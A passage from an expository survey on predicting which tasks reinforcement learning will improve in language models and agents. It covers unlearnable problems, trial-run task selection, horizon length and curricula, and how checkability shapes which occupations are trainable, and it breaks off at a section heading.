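Chen and colleagues found that the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems remained even when every problem had the same number of correct attempts. To test whether the unlearnable problems produce too few correct attempts, they sampled four times as many attempts and used exactly one correct and seven incorrect ones for every problem, reusing an old correct attempt if there was no new one. The gap also remained after training on the unlearnable problems alone with groups of 64 attempts, and after supervised training on correct solutions from another model.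 Loosening the algorithm's limits on large updates didn't help, and neither did removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

GPT-5 then wrote five similar problems for each unlearnable one and broke the original into easier parts. The model being trained learned the parts more easily than it had learned the ordinary learnable problems, but its scores on the originals hardly changed. A slight rise late in training was probably due to memorisation, because pass@16 on separate test problems was falling by then.

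Chen and colleagues use gradients to explain why some problems are unlearnable. The gradient of an attempt is the direction in which learning from it would move the model's parameters. If two problems have similar gradients, practising one should help with the other. Chen and colleagues averaged the gradients of correct attempts at each problem and found that those of unlearnable problems were unlike those of other problems and unlike one another. Many of the correct answers also came from bad reasoning, so rewarding them teaches the model nothing that would work on other problems. For example, one model was asked for the volume of a three-dimensional region but treated it as a flat square, calculated an area of 256, multiplied by an unexplained 1/8 and got the right answer, 32.

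Extra pretraining on mathematics made the gradients of hard problems more similar to those of other problems, so the difficulty may lie in how the starting model represents the hard problems. But the experiment measured only gradients, so it did not show that the extra pretraining made any unlearnable problem learnable.

### Unlearnable or badly measured?

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the smallest of the three models, using five training runs and 1,023 problems. The supposedly unlearnable problems did improve. Their average reward rose by 0.042 per 100 training steps, compared with 0.112 for the learnable problems and 0.380 for the easy ones. In a separate test with 256 attempts per problem, the unlearnable group's pass rate rose by 12 to 13 percentage points over 120 steps, enough to lift its average above the 10% threshold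 that defined the group.

Chakma and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens in training, while the original code allowed 5,120 by default, so the rates might differ in the original setting. Even so, the slow improvement is hard to explain if the barrier to learning is fixed.

The list of unlearnable problems was also unstable. Chakma and colleagues began with 292 hard problems and removed those with no success during training. Removing every problem that went unsolved in at least one of the five runs left 74, while removing only those unsolved in all five left 228. The original rule also has a flaw that gets worse with more runs. It keeps a problem only if it looks hard in every run, and with enough runs, only problems that the model never solves will meet that condition. Because the rule also excludes problems without any success, the list would eventually be empty. The model could also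 solve many of the problems it had failed throughout a training run. In a later test with 128 attempts, it solved 116 of the 218 problems excluded for this reason at least once.

Much of the disagreement between runs was sampling error. Chakma and colleagues tested one unchanged model twice, with 32 attempts per problem each time, and listed the hard problems from each test. Of the problems on either list, 80% were on both. For two separately trained models, the figure was 75%, so most of the disagreement would have occurred without any difference in training.

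They estimated how many attempts per problem would make the list reproducible. The lists from two tests of the same model would overlap by about 63% with 8 attempts, 73% with 16, and 80% with 40. They fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 attempts in advance, and the measured overlaps fell within the predicted ranges. By extrapolation, a 90% overlap would take about 242 attempts per problem, though this depends on how many problems lie near the threshold. Sorting 100 repair tasks would then take 24,200 attempts, about as many as Li and colleagues used for an entire training run of their repair agent.

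The gradient evidence weakens for a similar reason. Gradients from easy problems were 2.33 times as similar to one another as those from unlearnable problems. But the model produced a median of 65 correct attempts at the easy problems and 8 at the unlearnable ones, and averaging over fewer attempts gives noisier gradients, which look less alike. When Chakma and colleagues used 11 correct attempts for every problem, the ratio fell to 1.54. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had enough correct attempts for this comparison, and those were probably the easier ones, so the corrected ratio may not apply to the others.

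A difference in learning speed remains after these corrections. The unlearnable problems produced fewer mixed groups, but about a fifth of them had at least as many as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly. Nobody has yet explained why. A forecaster can reasonably predict that such problems will improve more slowly as a group, but a handful of attempts is too little evidence to conclude that a particular one won't improve.

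An unreliable list may still be good enough for choosing training data. Chakma and colleagues trained models with two versions of the exclusion rule, one that removed 5% of the usable training signal and one that removed 28%. The models' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero in this experiment.

### A short trial run

Zhou and colleagues, who introduced the distinction between solvability and learnability, found that learnability is fairly reproducible when the starting model, algorithm and settings stay the same. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on two sets of 512 problems that had 256 in common, and on the full set of 2,048. They sorted each problem into one of six patterns, such as a steady rise, a flat line or a decline. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement on the shared problems was 0.776 for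 the six patterns and 0.879 for whether a problem was learnable.

Finding this out by full training defeats the purpose of a forecast, so they developed a cheaper method called TrajVal. It trains the starting model on a small random sample of the tasks, then tests both the original and the trained copy on all of them. Each task gets the score

(1 − pass rate before) × (rise in pass rate)

with any fall counted as zero. A task that goes from 10% to 30% scores 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, while one that goes from 70% to 90% scores only 0.06 because it has less left to gain. In the main run, the algorithm samples high-scoring tasks more often.

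The trial run's ranking of tasks had a correlation with full training's ranking of 0.940 for early pass rates and 0.876 for late ones. These figures don't show how well the trial run predicts improvement, because two accurate rankings of pass rates can still give a poor ranking of the differences between them. Duan's results show that pass rates are much easier to predict than improvements.

Zhou and colleagues ran a stronger test that compared tasks with similar starting pass rates. They divided the tasks into three bands by starting pass rate, then split each band into tasks with larger and smaller rises in the trial run. Training on the tasks with larger rises gave better results in all three bands, for both mathematics and logic puzzles. In the lowest band for mathematics, where the model had succeeded in only about one attempt in 600, the best test accuracy was 43.4% after training on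 the tasks with larger rises and 33.8% after training on the others. The trial run therefore provided information that the starting pass rate didn't. However, it predicted which tasks were useful to train on, which is related to but different from predicting which tasks will themselves improve.

In ordinary use, the benefits were modest. On mathematics, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 41.1% instead of 39.7%, and matched uniform sampling's best result in about two-thirds of the steps. A trial with 256 tasks instead of 512 gave almost no improvement on mathematics, and one with 1,024 did worse than 512. Given these results and only two runs per setting, the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

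The trial is also practical for mathematics problems but too large for software-repair agents. By default it uses about 3% of the tasks, but it goes through them 20 times and makes 16 attempts at each task on every pass. The total is 163,840 attempts, almost seven times as many as in Li and colleagues' main training run for software repair. The ranking was close to its final form after 14 passes, so the trial could be somewhat shorter. Repair agents would need a version with far fewer attempts, and nobody has shown that it would produce the same ranking.

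### Predicting the effect of a different reward

A laboratory may already have trained a model for one reward and want to know what another reward would produce. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, predict the resulting policy without training it. They assume the objective from the previous section, which is to maximise reward minus β times the distance from the base model. The best policy for a reward r then gives each response a probability proportional to

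π_base × e^(r/β)

Suppose π₁ and π₂ are the best policies for two rewards, and the new reward is a₁ times the first plus a₂ times the second. The exponentials multiply, so the new policy is proportional to

π_base × (π₁/π_base)^a₁ × (π₂/π_base)^a₂

Suppose a response has a probability of 1% under the base model, 4% under the first policy and 2% under the second. With equal weights of ½, the formula gives 1% × √4 × √2, or about 2.8%, before rescaling so that all probabilities add up to 1. The method applies the formula one token at a time, which is an approximation. When the weights are unknown, it estimates them from a small set of scored responses.

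In a test on mathematics, Hamidieh and colleagues combined a policy trained for correct answers with one trained on response length to predict the result of training a model on the combined reward. The prediction came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average response length. In a small test on tool calls with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the method also reproduced the trade-off between correct calls and short reasoning.

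Results were harder to predict for rewards that are not combinations of earlier ones. For these, Hamidieh and colleagues calculate a coverage score, which measures how well the existing policies account for the new reward on sample responses. This is different from a base model's coverage of good responses. They tested whether each prediction recovered at least half of the improvement in reward, and whether it came closer to the trained policy than the base model did. Three of the 23 predictions with adequate coverage failed both tests, compared with 15 of the 27 with poor coverage. A forecaster can therefore tell in advance which predictions to distrust, though the score could miss a rare way of exploiting the reward if it never appeared in the samples.

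For the repair agent, a method like this might preview the effect of adding a penalty for long attempts to the reward, but it would not predict which new bugs the agent will learn to fix. Hamidieh and colleagues changed only the reward, kept the training tasks fixed, and have not tested the method on a new set of tasks.

### What carries over to agents

No published study appears to have measured a noise ceiling for multi-step agent tasks. The closest evidence on a large model comes from *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026). The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells training data and built the 1,700 tasks they used. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, to change software projects and complete command-line tasks, then tested it on six benchmarks outside the training set.

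| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 |

The six benchmarks rank in the same order before and after training, so the starting score predicts the ranking of final scores. But the rank correlation between the starting score and the gains is only 0.2. Duan found the same pattern for single problems. The evidence here is limited, because there are only six benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, and the gain on SWE-Marathon is four extra tasks out of 20.

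The pass rate doesn't show how close an agent's failed attempts came to passing. In an evaluation by Mehta and colleagues, the agent failed 83 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks before training, but its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. On one task, it built almost everything correctly but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them in the right place and passed all 137. The share of tests passed might therefore predict improvement better than the pass rate does, at least when the reward gives partial credit, as it did here. To find out, one would have to check whether the tasks that training fixes are the ones the agent had come closest to passing.

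Some developers already act on a much cruder forecast. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) trained a model to write software repairs and ignored any task for which none of 16 attempts scored above 0.5, because such tasks made training less stable and less effective. This may well be good engineering, but 16 poor attempts are weak evidence of whether a task would improve later, after the model has learned from other tasks.

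Measuring what a model knows about its environment may also help predict improvement. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) describes an experiment by Gupta and colleagues in which models learned to solve Rubik's cubes. Before reinforcement learning with GRPO, the researchers tested how accurately they could read the cube's state from each model's internal activity. Models with more accurate readings gained more from the training. This is one of the few cases where an early measurement predicted gains on a task with many steps, but the experiment compared models on one puzzle and did not compare tasks.

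The quality of single actions looks like a less promising predictor. When Zhu and colleagues trained an agent on a multi-turn programming task, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.33, while the average score of individual steps fell by about 0.10. A forecaster who looked only at step scores would have missed the better error recovery described in the previous section and concluded that the agent was getting worse.

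Repeating Duan's study with repair agents would take a lot of computation. For the distilled model alone, the main analysis used about 100,000 attempts at 156 problems, not counting the attempts needed to find those problems. Each attempt was one written answer, whereas a repair agent's attempt can take up to 100 turns in a software project. The study would also require several independent training runs from the same starting model. Large laboratories probably have such runs from their own development work, so they could already use one version of an agent to predict which tasks the next run will improve. Outsiders could do the same for open models when several groups train the same one. For closed models, they mainly see the released version, and usually not the model its training started from.

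## Are longer tasks always harder to learn?

Outsiders rarely see a laboratory's training runs, but they can usually estimate how long a task is. Length would be a convenient predictor if longer tasks were always harder to learn, and a simple calculation suggests that they are. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake in 37% of attempts. With 95% accuracy per step, it does so in 0.6% of attempts.

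### Compounding error

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation into a formula. If p is the chance of getting a step right, the chance of getting t steps right is p^t, and the longest task the agent completes with probability s is about

H_s = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at 50%, this gives about 14 steps for an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. A forecaster who looked only at short tests would see accuracy rise from 99% to 99.9% and might conclude that progress had stalled, although the agent could now handle tasks ten times as long.

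The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and that a single mistake ruins the attempt. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, it is given one of the words and adds that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts, which corresponds to an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn.

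Accuracy fell during the task partly because the models could see their own mistakes. When the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with ones that contained more errors, it made more errors at turn 100. Even very large models that were nearly perfect when their earlier answers were all correct showed this effect. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, or about one mistake in 10,000 steps, while large models that answered directly could add no more than six. Adding numbers is much simpler than repairing software, but the result shows that the error rate per step can fall low enough for models to complete very long tasks.

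The second assumption matters at least as much. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 5% of its steps but corrects 90% of those mistakes. Only 0.5% of its steps then leave lasting damage. If the turn limit leaves room for the corrections, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.6% to 61%, which is better than that of an agent that makes a fifth as many mistakes but never corrects them. The better recovery that Zhu and colleagues found after training can therefore make a large difference on long tasks.

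### Learning a long task all at once

An agent that often fails at a long task can still learn it if it succeeds often enough to be rewarded. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, prove how this depends on length. In their model, a task is a chain of H steps, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if every step is right. Its chance of success is the product

s_H = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_H

where q_k is the chance of getting step k right after getting all the earlier ones right. Each training update averages over N attempts. For long chains, the ratio of useful signal to random noise in the update is roughly proportional to N × s_H. Since s_H shrinks exponentially as the chain gets longer, N has to grow exponentially to compensate.

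A curriculum avoids this by training the agent on one step, then on chains of two, then three, adding a step each time the newest one becomes reliable. Motwani and colleagues prove that N then needs to grow only in proportion to H.

Consider an agent that initially gets each step right half of the time. It completes a ten-step chain once in 1,024 attempts and a 20-step chain about once in a million. Now suppose it trains on a curriculum that adds one step at a time, with the goal of completing the whole chain half of the time. For a ten-step chain, each step must reach 93.3% reliability. When the tenth step is added, the agent gets the first nine right in 54% of attempts and the new one half of the time, so it succeeds in 27% of attempts. For a 20-step chain, each step must reach 96.6% reliability, and the agent succeeds in 26% of attempts when the last step is added, about as often as with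 ten steps.

Longer chains require more work at the end of each stage. By then the agent fails the newest step only about once in 15 tries for the ten-step chain and once in 29 for the 20-step chain, and a batch has to be large enough to contain some of these failures.

In the proof, rewarding each correct step has the same advantage as a curriculum. Training on a random mixture of lengths also works in theory, but it takes about H times as long as the curriculum because most updates use chains too short or too long for the agent to learn anything new.

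These results rest on strong assumptions. Each depth has separate parameters, so practice on short chains can't teach the agent what it needs only on longer ones. The agent doesn't forget earlier steps and starts with a reasonable chance of getting each new step right. The exponential slowdown applies to the start of training and shrinks once successes become common.

### What the curriculum achieved in practice

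Motwani and colleagues tested the idea by chaining school mathematics problems, so that the answer to one became a number in the next. In their example, a babysitter's earnings in the first problem determine the price of a wallet in the second. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 200 steps at each chain length from one to five problems, and compared this schedule with others that used the same compute. The table shows the percentage of chains each version solved.

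| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Random mixture of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

In the first row, the compounding formula predicts that a model that solves 82.8% of single problems will solve 57% of chains of three, but the model solved only 20%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that a chain requires additional skills, such as keeping track of intermediate answers. Training on single problems raised accuracy on those problems by four points but barely improved these skills, so a forecaster who used the formula to predict the resulting gain on long chains would have been wrong.

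The curriculum nearly tripled the success rate on chains of five problems. It also helped on chains of six to eight, which were longer than any in training, although the model solved fewer than 4% of them. The gain on these longer chains persisted with 128 attempts per problem, which is some evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make existing solutions more reliable. On the 2024 AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5% with the curriculum and to 6.9% with ordinary training on single problems.

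The experiment's chains of five problems are too short to test the exponential part of the theorem. At a starting success rate of 3.6%, up to 44% of groups of 16 attempts would include a success, so the run on chains of five had rewards to learn from and still got worse. The random mixture also did much worse than no training, whereas the theory predicts only slow learning. Something else, perhaps unstable training, probably contributed to both failures and to the curriculum's apparent advantage.

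Laboratories that have many short tasks and few long ones may be able to substitute short tasks for some of the long ones. In another test, Motwani and colleagues halved the number of four-problem chains and added single problems instead. Accuracy on four-problem chains was 16.1%, compared with 16.6% when training used equal numbers of each length, but the model had to process 24% more text in training.

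### Bundled actions and subgoals

Long tasks usually differ from short ones in more than length. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of length by building tasks with the same rules and the same kind of reasoning that differed only in the number of actions required. Increasing length alone made training severely unstable. More steps gave the agent more chances to make mistakes and made it harder to tell which actions had caused a success or failure.

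One remedy in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* is to give the agent *macro actions* that each carry out several ordinary actions. Together with subgoals, macro actions made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. For the repair agent, a macro action might find the failing test, run it and display the relevant code.

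The benefit of macro actions depends on how reliable they are. An agent that gets 90% of its actions right completes a 60-action task without a mistake about once in 560 attempts. If macro actions of five steps each reduce the task to 12 choices, and the agent gets 90% of those right, it succeeds 28% of the time. But if each macro action works only 59% of the time, as five separate actions would, the agent still succeeds only about once in 560 attempts. Macro actions therefore help most when ordinary software can carry out the bundled steps without error.

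Subgoals divide a task into parts that training can reward separately, without changing the number of actions. Wang and colleagues designed the milestone method described earlier to keep the algorithm from penalizing good early actions because of a later failure. HiMAC (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agent write a plan first and then choose actions for each part of it.

Smaller subgoals are not always better. *StructRL* (2026) divided robot tasks into more and more subtasks and found that success first rose and then fell, with a proportionally larger loss on longer tasks. Some of the decline may come from badly chosen subtasks, because this test dropped the paper's usual requirements that every subtask be checkable and represent real progress. A forecaster would need to know whether a task has useful intermediate goals, not just how many could be defined.

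Adding data may help less than shortening the task. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of earlier attempts. Many algorithms stopped improving well below the best possible performance, even with up to 1,000 times as much data as usual. The paper attributes this mainly to the length of the tasks.

An agent that has learned a short version of a task may not need to train on the long one. Kim and colleagues found that agents trained with shorter horizons often handled longer versions without further training, but other experiments found less transfer. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had learned from examples completed every four-step task, but only 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. Tong, Ye and colleagues found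 in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (2026) that models trained to plan shortest paths handled new maps but failed on longer routes. A forecaster can check for transfer with little compute by testing the agent on tasks slightly longer than those it trained on.

### Longer attempts in stages, or a start near the goal

A laboratory can also keep the tasks the same and lengthen the attempts as the agent improves. A weak agent with a high turn limit often goes wrong early and fills the remaining turns with useless actions, which then become part of its training data. *Long-MDR* (2026) therefore trains research agents with a low limit on tool calls and raises it in stages to 75 turns. In a run with the full limit from the start, early scores on held-out tasks were close to those of a run limited to 25 turns, then fell with further training. The higher limit therefore brought little early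 benefit, but this comparison doesn't measure how much the gradual increase helped.

*KLong* (2026) trains an agent on tasks that exceed the usual limits on time and text length, raising the time limit in stages. The agent substantially outperformed strong alternatives, but it had also learned from segments of recorded long attempts before reinforcement learning, so the staged limits may explain only part of the gain. *Elastic Horizon* likewise argues that the limit should follow the agent's competence. Its mixed results with a fixed limit of 50 turns, described earlier, suggest that the right limit also depends on the environment.

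This approach works only if the agent can finish some tasks within the early limit. A task that requires 40 actions gives no final reward when attempts are limited to 25, however skilled the agent is.

Starting near the goal avoids that problem. The laboratory takes a successful attempt, restores the environment to its state just before the end and has the agent finish from there. As the agent improves, the laboratory moves the starting point back towards the beginning. In the ten-step example, an agent that starts after nine correct steps succeeds half the time, compared with once in 1,024 attempts from the beginning.

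Measurements in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* suggest why this could work for language models. Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model completed none of the 16-step tasks, but it chose the right next action 36% of the time when all the earlier actions were correct. If it was about as accurate on the last step, it would have earned a reward in about a third of attempts that started there. But the laboratory first needs at least one successful attempt and an environment that it can restore. The agent also has to practise complete attempts eventually, because its own early actions may lead to situations missing from the successful example.

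### Does training cost grow in proportion to length?

Forecasters once used a simpler rule, that the computation needed to learn a task grows in proportion to its *horizon length*, roughly the time between an action and the feedback that shows whether it was good. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used this rule to estimate when computers would become powerful enough to train transformative AI. As *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* quotes it, her formula multiplies the computation that a model uses per second of experience by the horizon length in seconds and by a term that depends on the model's size. If feedback took a day instead of a second, training would cost 86,400 times as much. (Cotra called her multiplier the "effective horizon length", but it is not the effective horizon that Laidlaw and colleagues calculate from random play.)

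Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, provide the most direct evidence for the rule. They trained models to label handwritten digits, with an immediate reward for each correct label. The digits were unrelated, but the algorithm also credited each reward to earlier labels, over a horizon h that ranged from 1 to 256. Every label therefore received credit for later successes that it had not caused, and this noise grew with h. The number of labels that a model needed to reach 99% accuracy closely followed

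a + b × h

except at short horizons and for large models, where the fit was worse. The fixed part, a, is the cost of learning the task with immediate feedback, and b × h is the cost of sorting out which action deserves credit. If a were a million and b 10,000, lengthening the horizon from 1 to 10 would raise the cost by only 9%, while lengthening it from 1,000 to 10,000 would multiply it by about nine. Cotra's rule is thus a good approximation only once the second part dominates, and Hilton and colleagues don't know whether it does in any realistic task.

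The experiment also gave the agent a reward for every correct label and never required it to explore. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* explains that the fixed part makes the amount of training needed smaller than a strictly proportional rule would suggest, while rare rewards could make it larger. Motwani and colleagues prove that when a reward depends on every step being right, the amount of direct training needed grows exponentially with task length. The same added length can therefore increase the training needed for one task by a few percent and make another infeasible to learn.

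Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* makes a different objection. Some feedback on running a company takes months or years to arrive, but people learn much of the job from feedback that arrives far sooner. An AI developer can similarly train a model mostly on short tasks and use long ones only at the end. Language models already learn this way, since pretraining gives them feedback on every word. The essay tentatively concludes that the rule would overestimate how much training long tasks require, and that horizon length is too hard to measure for precise forecasts.

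Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, also moved in this direction. She brought her forecasts forward, to a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 60% by 2050, partly because training on short horizons now seemed more promising. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, argues that the original report's central date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. It attributes this mainly to the estimate of algorithmic progress, which was 30% a year in the report and about 200% in later data. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* responds that Cotra also got the amount of computation seriously wrong, and that this was the hard part of the problem.

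Astral Codex Ten argues that the choice of horizon made little difference to the forecast, partly because the high and low guesses cancelled out. But for any single guess, the choice matters a lot. A year contains about 30 million seconds, so by Cotra's rule, training with a one-year horizon requires 30 million times as much computation as training with a one-second horizon. If effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, the rate the retrospective reports, the industry would need about seven years to make up that difference. The retrospective also compares the horizons in Cotra's report with the length of tasks that AI systems can now complete. But Cotra's horizon describes the feedback during training, and a system trained mostly on short feedback loops may still complete long tasks. Its success would be evidence against the rule's usefulness, but it would not show how much computation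 training directly on those tasks would have required.

### When length is a poor guide

An agent's own attempts can make a task look much longer than it is. According to Wang and colleagues, who described the agent that kept waiting for a reply, repeated failures can make a 20-operation task take 80. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) instead measures a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. The gap between this minimum and the number of actions an agent actually takes can grow during training. On Sudoku puzzles in *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), an agent trained with GRPO used more and more unnecessary turns, while one trained with the paper's own method stayed close to the minimum.

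Even the minimum number of actions is a poor guide to how hard a task is to learn when the work can be divided. Suppose the repair agent has to fix 20 unrelated bugs and has a 50% chance of fixing each one. If a single test reports only whether all 20 are fixed, the agent passes about once in a million attempts. If each bug has its own test, the agent can work on one bug at a time and needs about 40 single-bug attempts in total.

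This could make very large software projects easier than their length suggests. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI agents would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the predicted horizon was only hours or days. A LessWrong commenter objected that people could split up much of this work, so its real horizon might be closer to a few days or a week. On that view, a forecaster should look at the longest piece an agent must complete before anything can be checked.

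Steps that depend on one another can be almost as easy to learn as separate ones if the agent quickly finds out whether each step worked and can undo it. This feedback doesn't have to be a reward. A code-repair agent that is rewarded only at the end can still run the project's existing tests after every edit, discard a bad edit and try again. If the repair takes 20 successful edits and each try has a 50% chance of working, the agent would need about 40 tries on average, and most runs would succeed with a limit of 50.

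The original calculation applies again when mistakes can't be undone. An agent that negotiates by email can't withdraw a careless offer, so a negotiation of 20 messages may be harder to learn than a task that takes 200 edits to a project whose earlier versions can be restored. A forecaster can measure how well an agent recovers by inserting a mistake at different points in an attempt, as Zhu and colleagues did, and counting how often the agent still finishes the task.

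## Which features of real work make it trainable?

To learn a job by trial and error, an agent needs somewhere to practise it. To train an agent to do a payroll clerk's job of working out wages from time sheets, a developer can invent a company with 50 employees, give the agent its records and payroll software, and compare the agent's payslips with the correct amounts. A chief executive who negotiates with a supplier also works largely through emails and documents, but no program can check whether the deal was good, and the supplier won't repeat the same negotiation a thousand times.

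Payroll suits training for several reasons. A program can check the result, because every payslip has a correct amount. The developer can simulate the setting and reset it for the next attempt at almost no cost. Feedback is frequent, since the program can mark each payslip separately. The agent can operate the software through commands, which is usually easier than clicking through screens designed for people. The work also leaves a product that a grader can inspect without watching the agent make it, whereas much of a therapist's work does not. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability* (2025), reduces the list to three requirements: the agent can start again, it can make many attempts, and an automatic process can reward each one.

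### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only seconds to check. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to check. The ideal task has five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely matches the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Training on such a task allows many updates, each based on plenty of information.

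Preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests saves somebody from reading the code line by line. How easy a task is to check therefore depends partly on how much a developer is willing to spend on preparation.

Wei's main evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade were easy to check, and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also notes that a hard-to-check benchmark would have struggled to become popular. Few of the popular benchmarks are therefore hard to check, so there is too little to compare against to show that AI learns hard-to-check tasks more slowly.

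Some tasks are easy to check but practically impossible to learn. A program can test a guess at an encryption key instantly, but a wrong guess gives no clue to the right one, as with the 20-step lock. Wei's prediction excludes tasks that are impossible to solve, but a forecaster can't identify those tasks from checkability alone. The forecaster also needs the starting model's pass rate or some other sign that good actions can be told apart from bad ones.

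Models have also learned tasks that are hard to check. Wei points out that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, yet language models learned to write essays early, by imitating human text. Karpathy allows for this, but considers imitation weaker than practice and thinks generalization from other tasks depends on luck. A more recent case is GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks such as making slides for a client. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that the experts rated the work of GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, as equal or better in about 71% of comparisons. This shows that models can learn some tasks fairly soon even if those tasks have no simple automatic check, but it doesn't prove that the skill came from other tasks, because OpenAI may have trained the model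 on similar work with some kind of grader.

A third problem is that a check may cover only part of the work. Anyone can try out a website like Instagram, Wei's example of an easy check, in a few minutes, but that won't reveal a security hole or show whether the site can handle a million users. Keles, whose earlier essay Wei recommends, argues that tests depend on what their author thought worth testing, and that two people would not write the same tests for the same system. The maintainers who would have rejected about half of the changes that passed automatic tests were judging qualities that the tests left out.

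Some AI developers expect checkability to matter for a long time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has no doubt that AI will do complete coding projects within ten years, but is less sure about planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel, because the results are hard to verify (quoted in Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*).

### Scoring 17,951 tasks

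Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) used these ideas to score every occupation in the United States on an RL Feasibility Index. They drew on O*NET, a government database of the tasks in each occupation. *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (2018) had already rated 18,156 O*NET tasks on their suitability for machine learning in general. The new index rates 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations on a narrower criterion, how feasible it would be to build a reinforcement learning environment for each task.

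A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, does the scoring. It first decides whether the task requires a physical body. If so, the task gets an index of 0, as 43.9% of tasks did. The model then scores each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, writing a short justification before each score. The instructions tell it to assume that training starts from a capable pretrained model, and to consider methods that exist now or could plausibly exist within five years. The index is

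100 × (average of the eight scores − 1) / 9

so a task with a 1 on every dimension gets 0 and a task with a 10 on every dimension gets 100. An occupation's index is the average over its tasks, with more important tasks counting for more.

The table applies the rubric by hand to the two jobs from the start of this section. The scores are only illustrative.

| Dimension | A score of 10 means | Payroll | Negotiation |
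|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can settle whether the result is right | 9 | 3 |
| Simulability | The setting is digital and costs almost nothing to copy | 9 | 2 |
| Observability | All relevant information is in structured digital form | 7 | 3 |
| Variability | Every instance has the same structure | 7 | 2 |
| Decision depth | The task takes a single step | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback | Every step gets an immediate, specific verdict | 8 | 3 |
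| Tool access | The agent can work entirely through text, code or commands | 6 | 7 |
| Output | The product is complete in itself and a grader can inspect it | 10 | 6 |

The payroll scores total 63, for an average of 7.875 and an index of about 76. The negotiation scores total 28, for an index of about 28. Tasks that pass the physical gate average 52. A rater who changed one score by one point would move the index by only 1.4, but scoring every dimension one point higher would raise it by 11.

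The RL Feasibility Index ranks data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks near the top. It gives 47 occupations a score of zero because their work is physical. Chief executives, musicians and curators score low even though much of their output is digital, because people disagree about what counts as success and the setting is hard to simulate. Most surprisingly, railroad conductors, power plant operators and air traffic controllers score above the median, because these workers choose among a limited number of actions and instruments show the results at once. A widely used 2024 index, which measures how much time language models could save on each task, puts them below the median.

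### How far to trust the index

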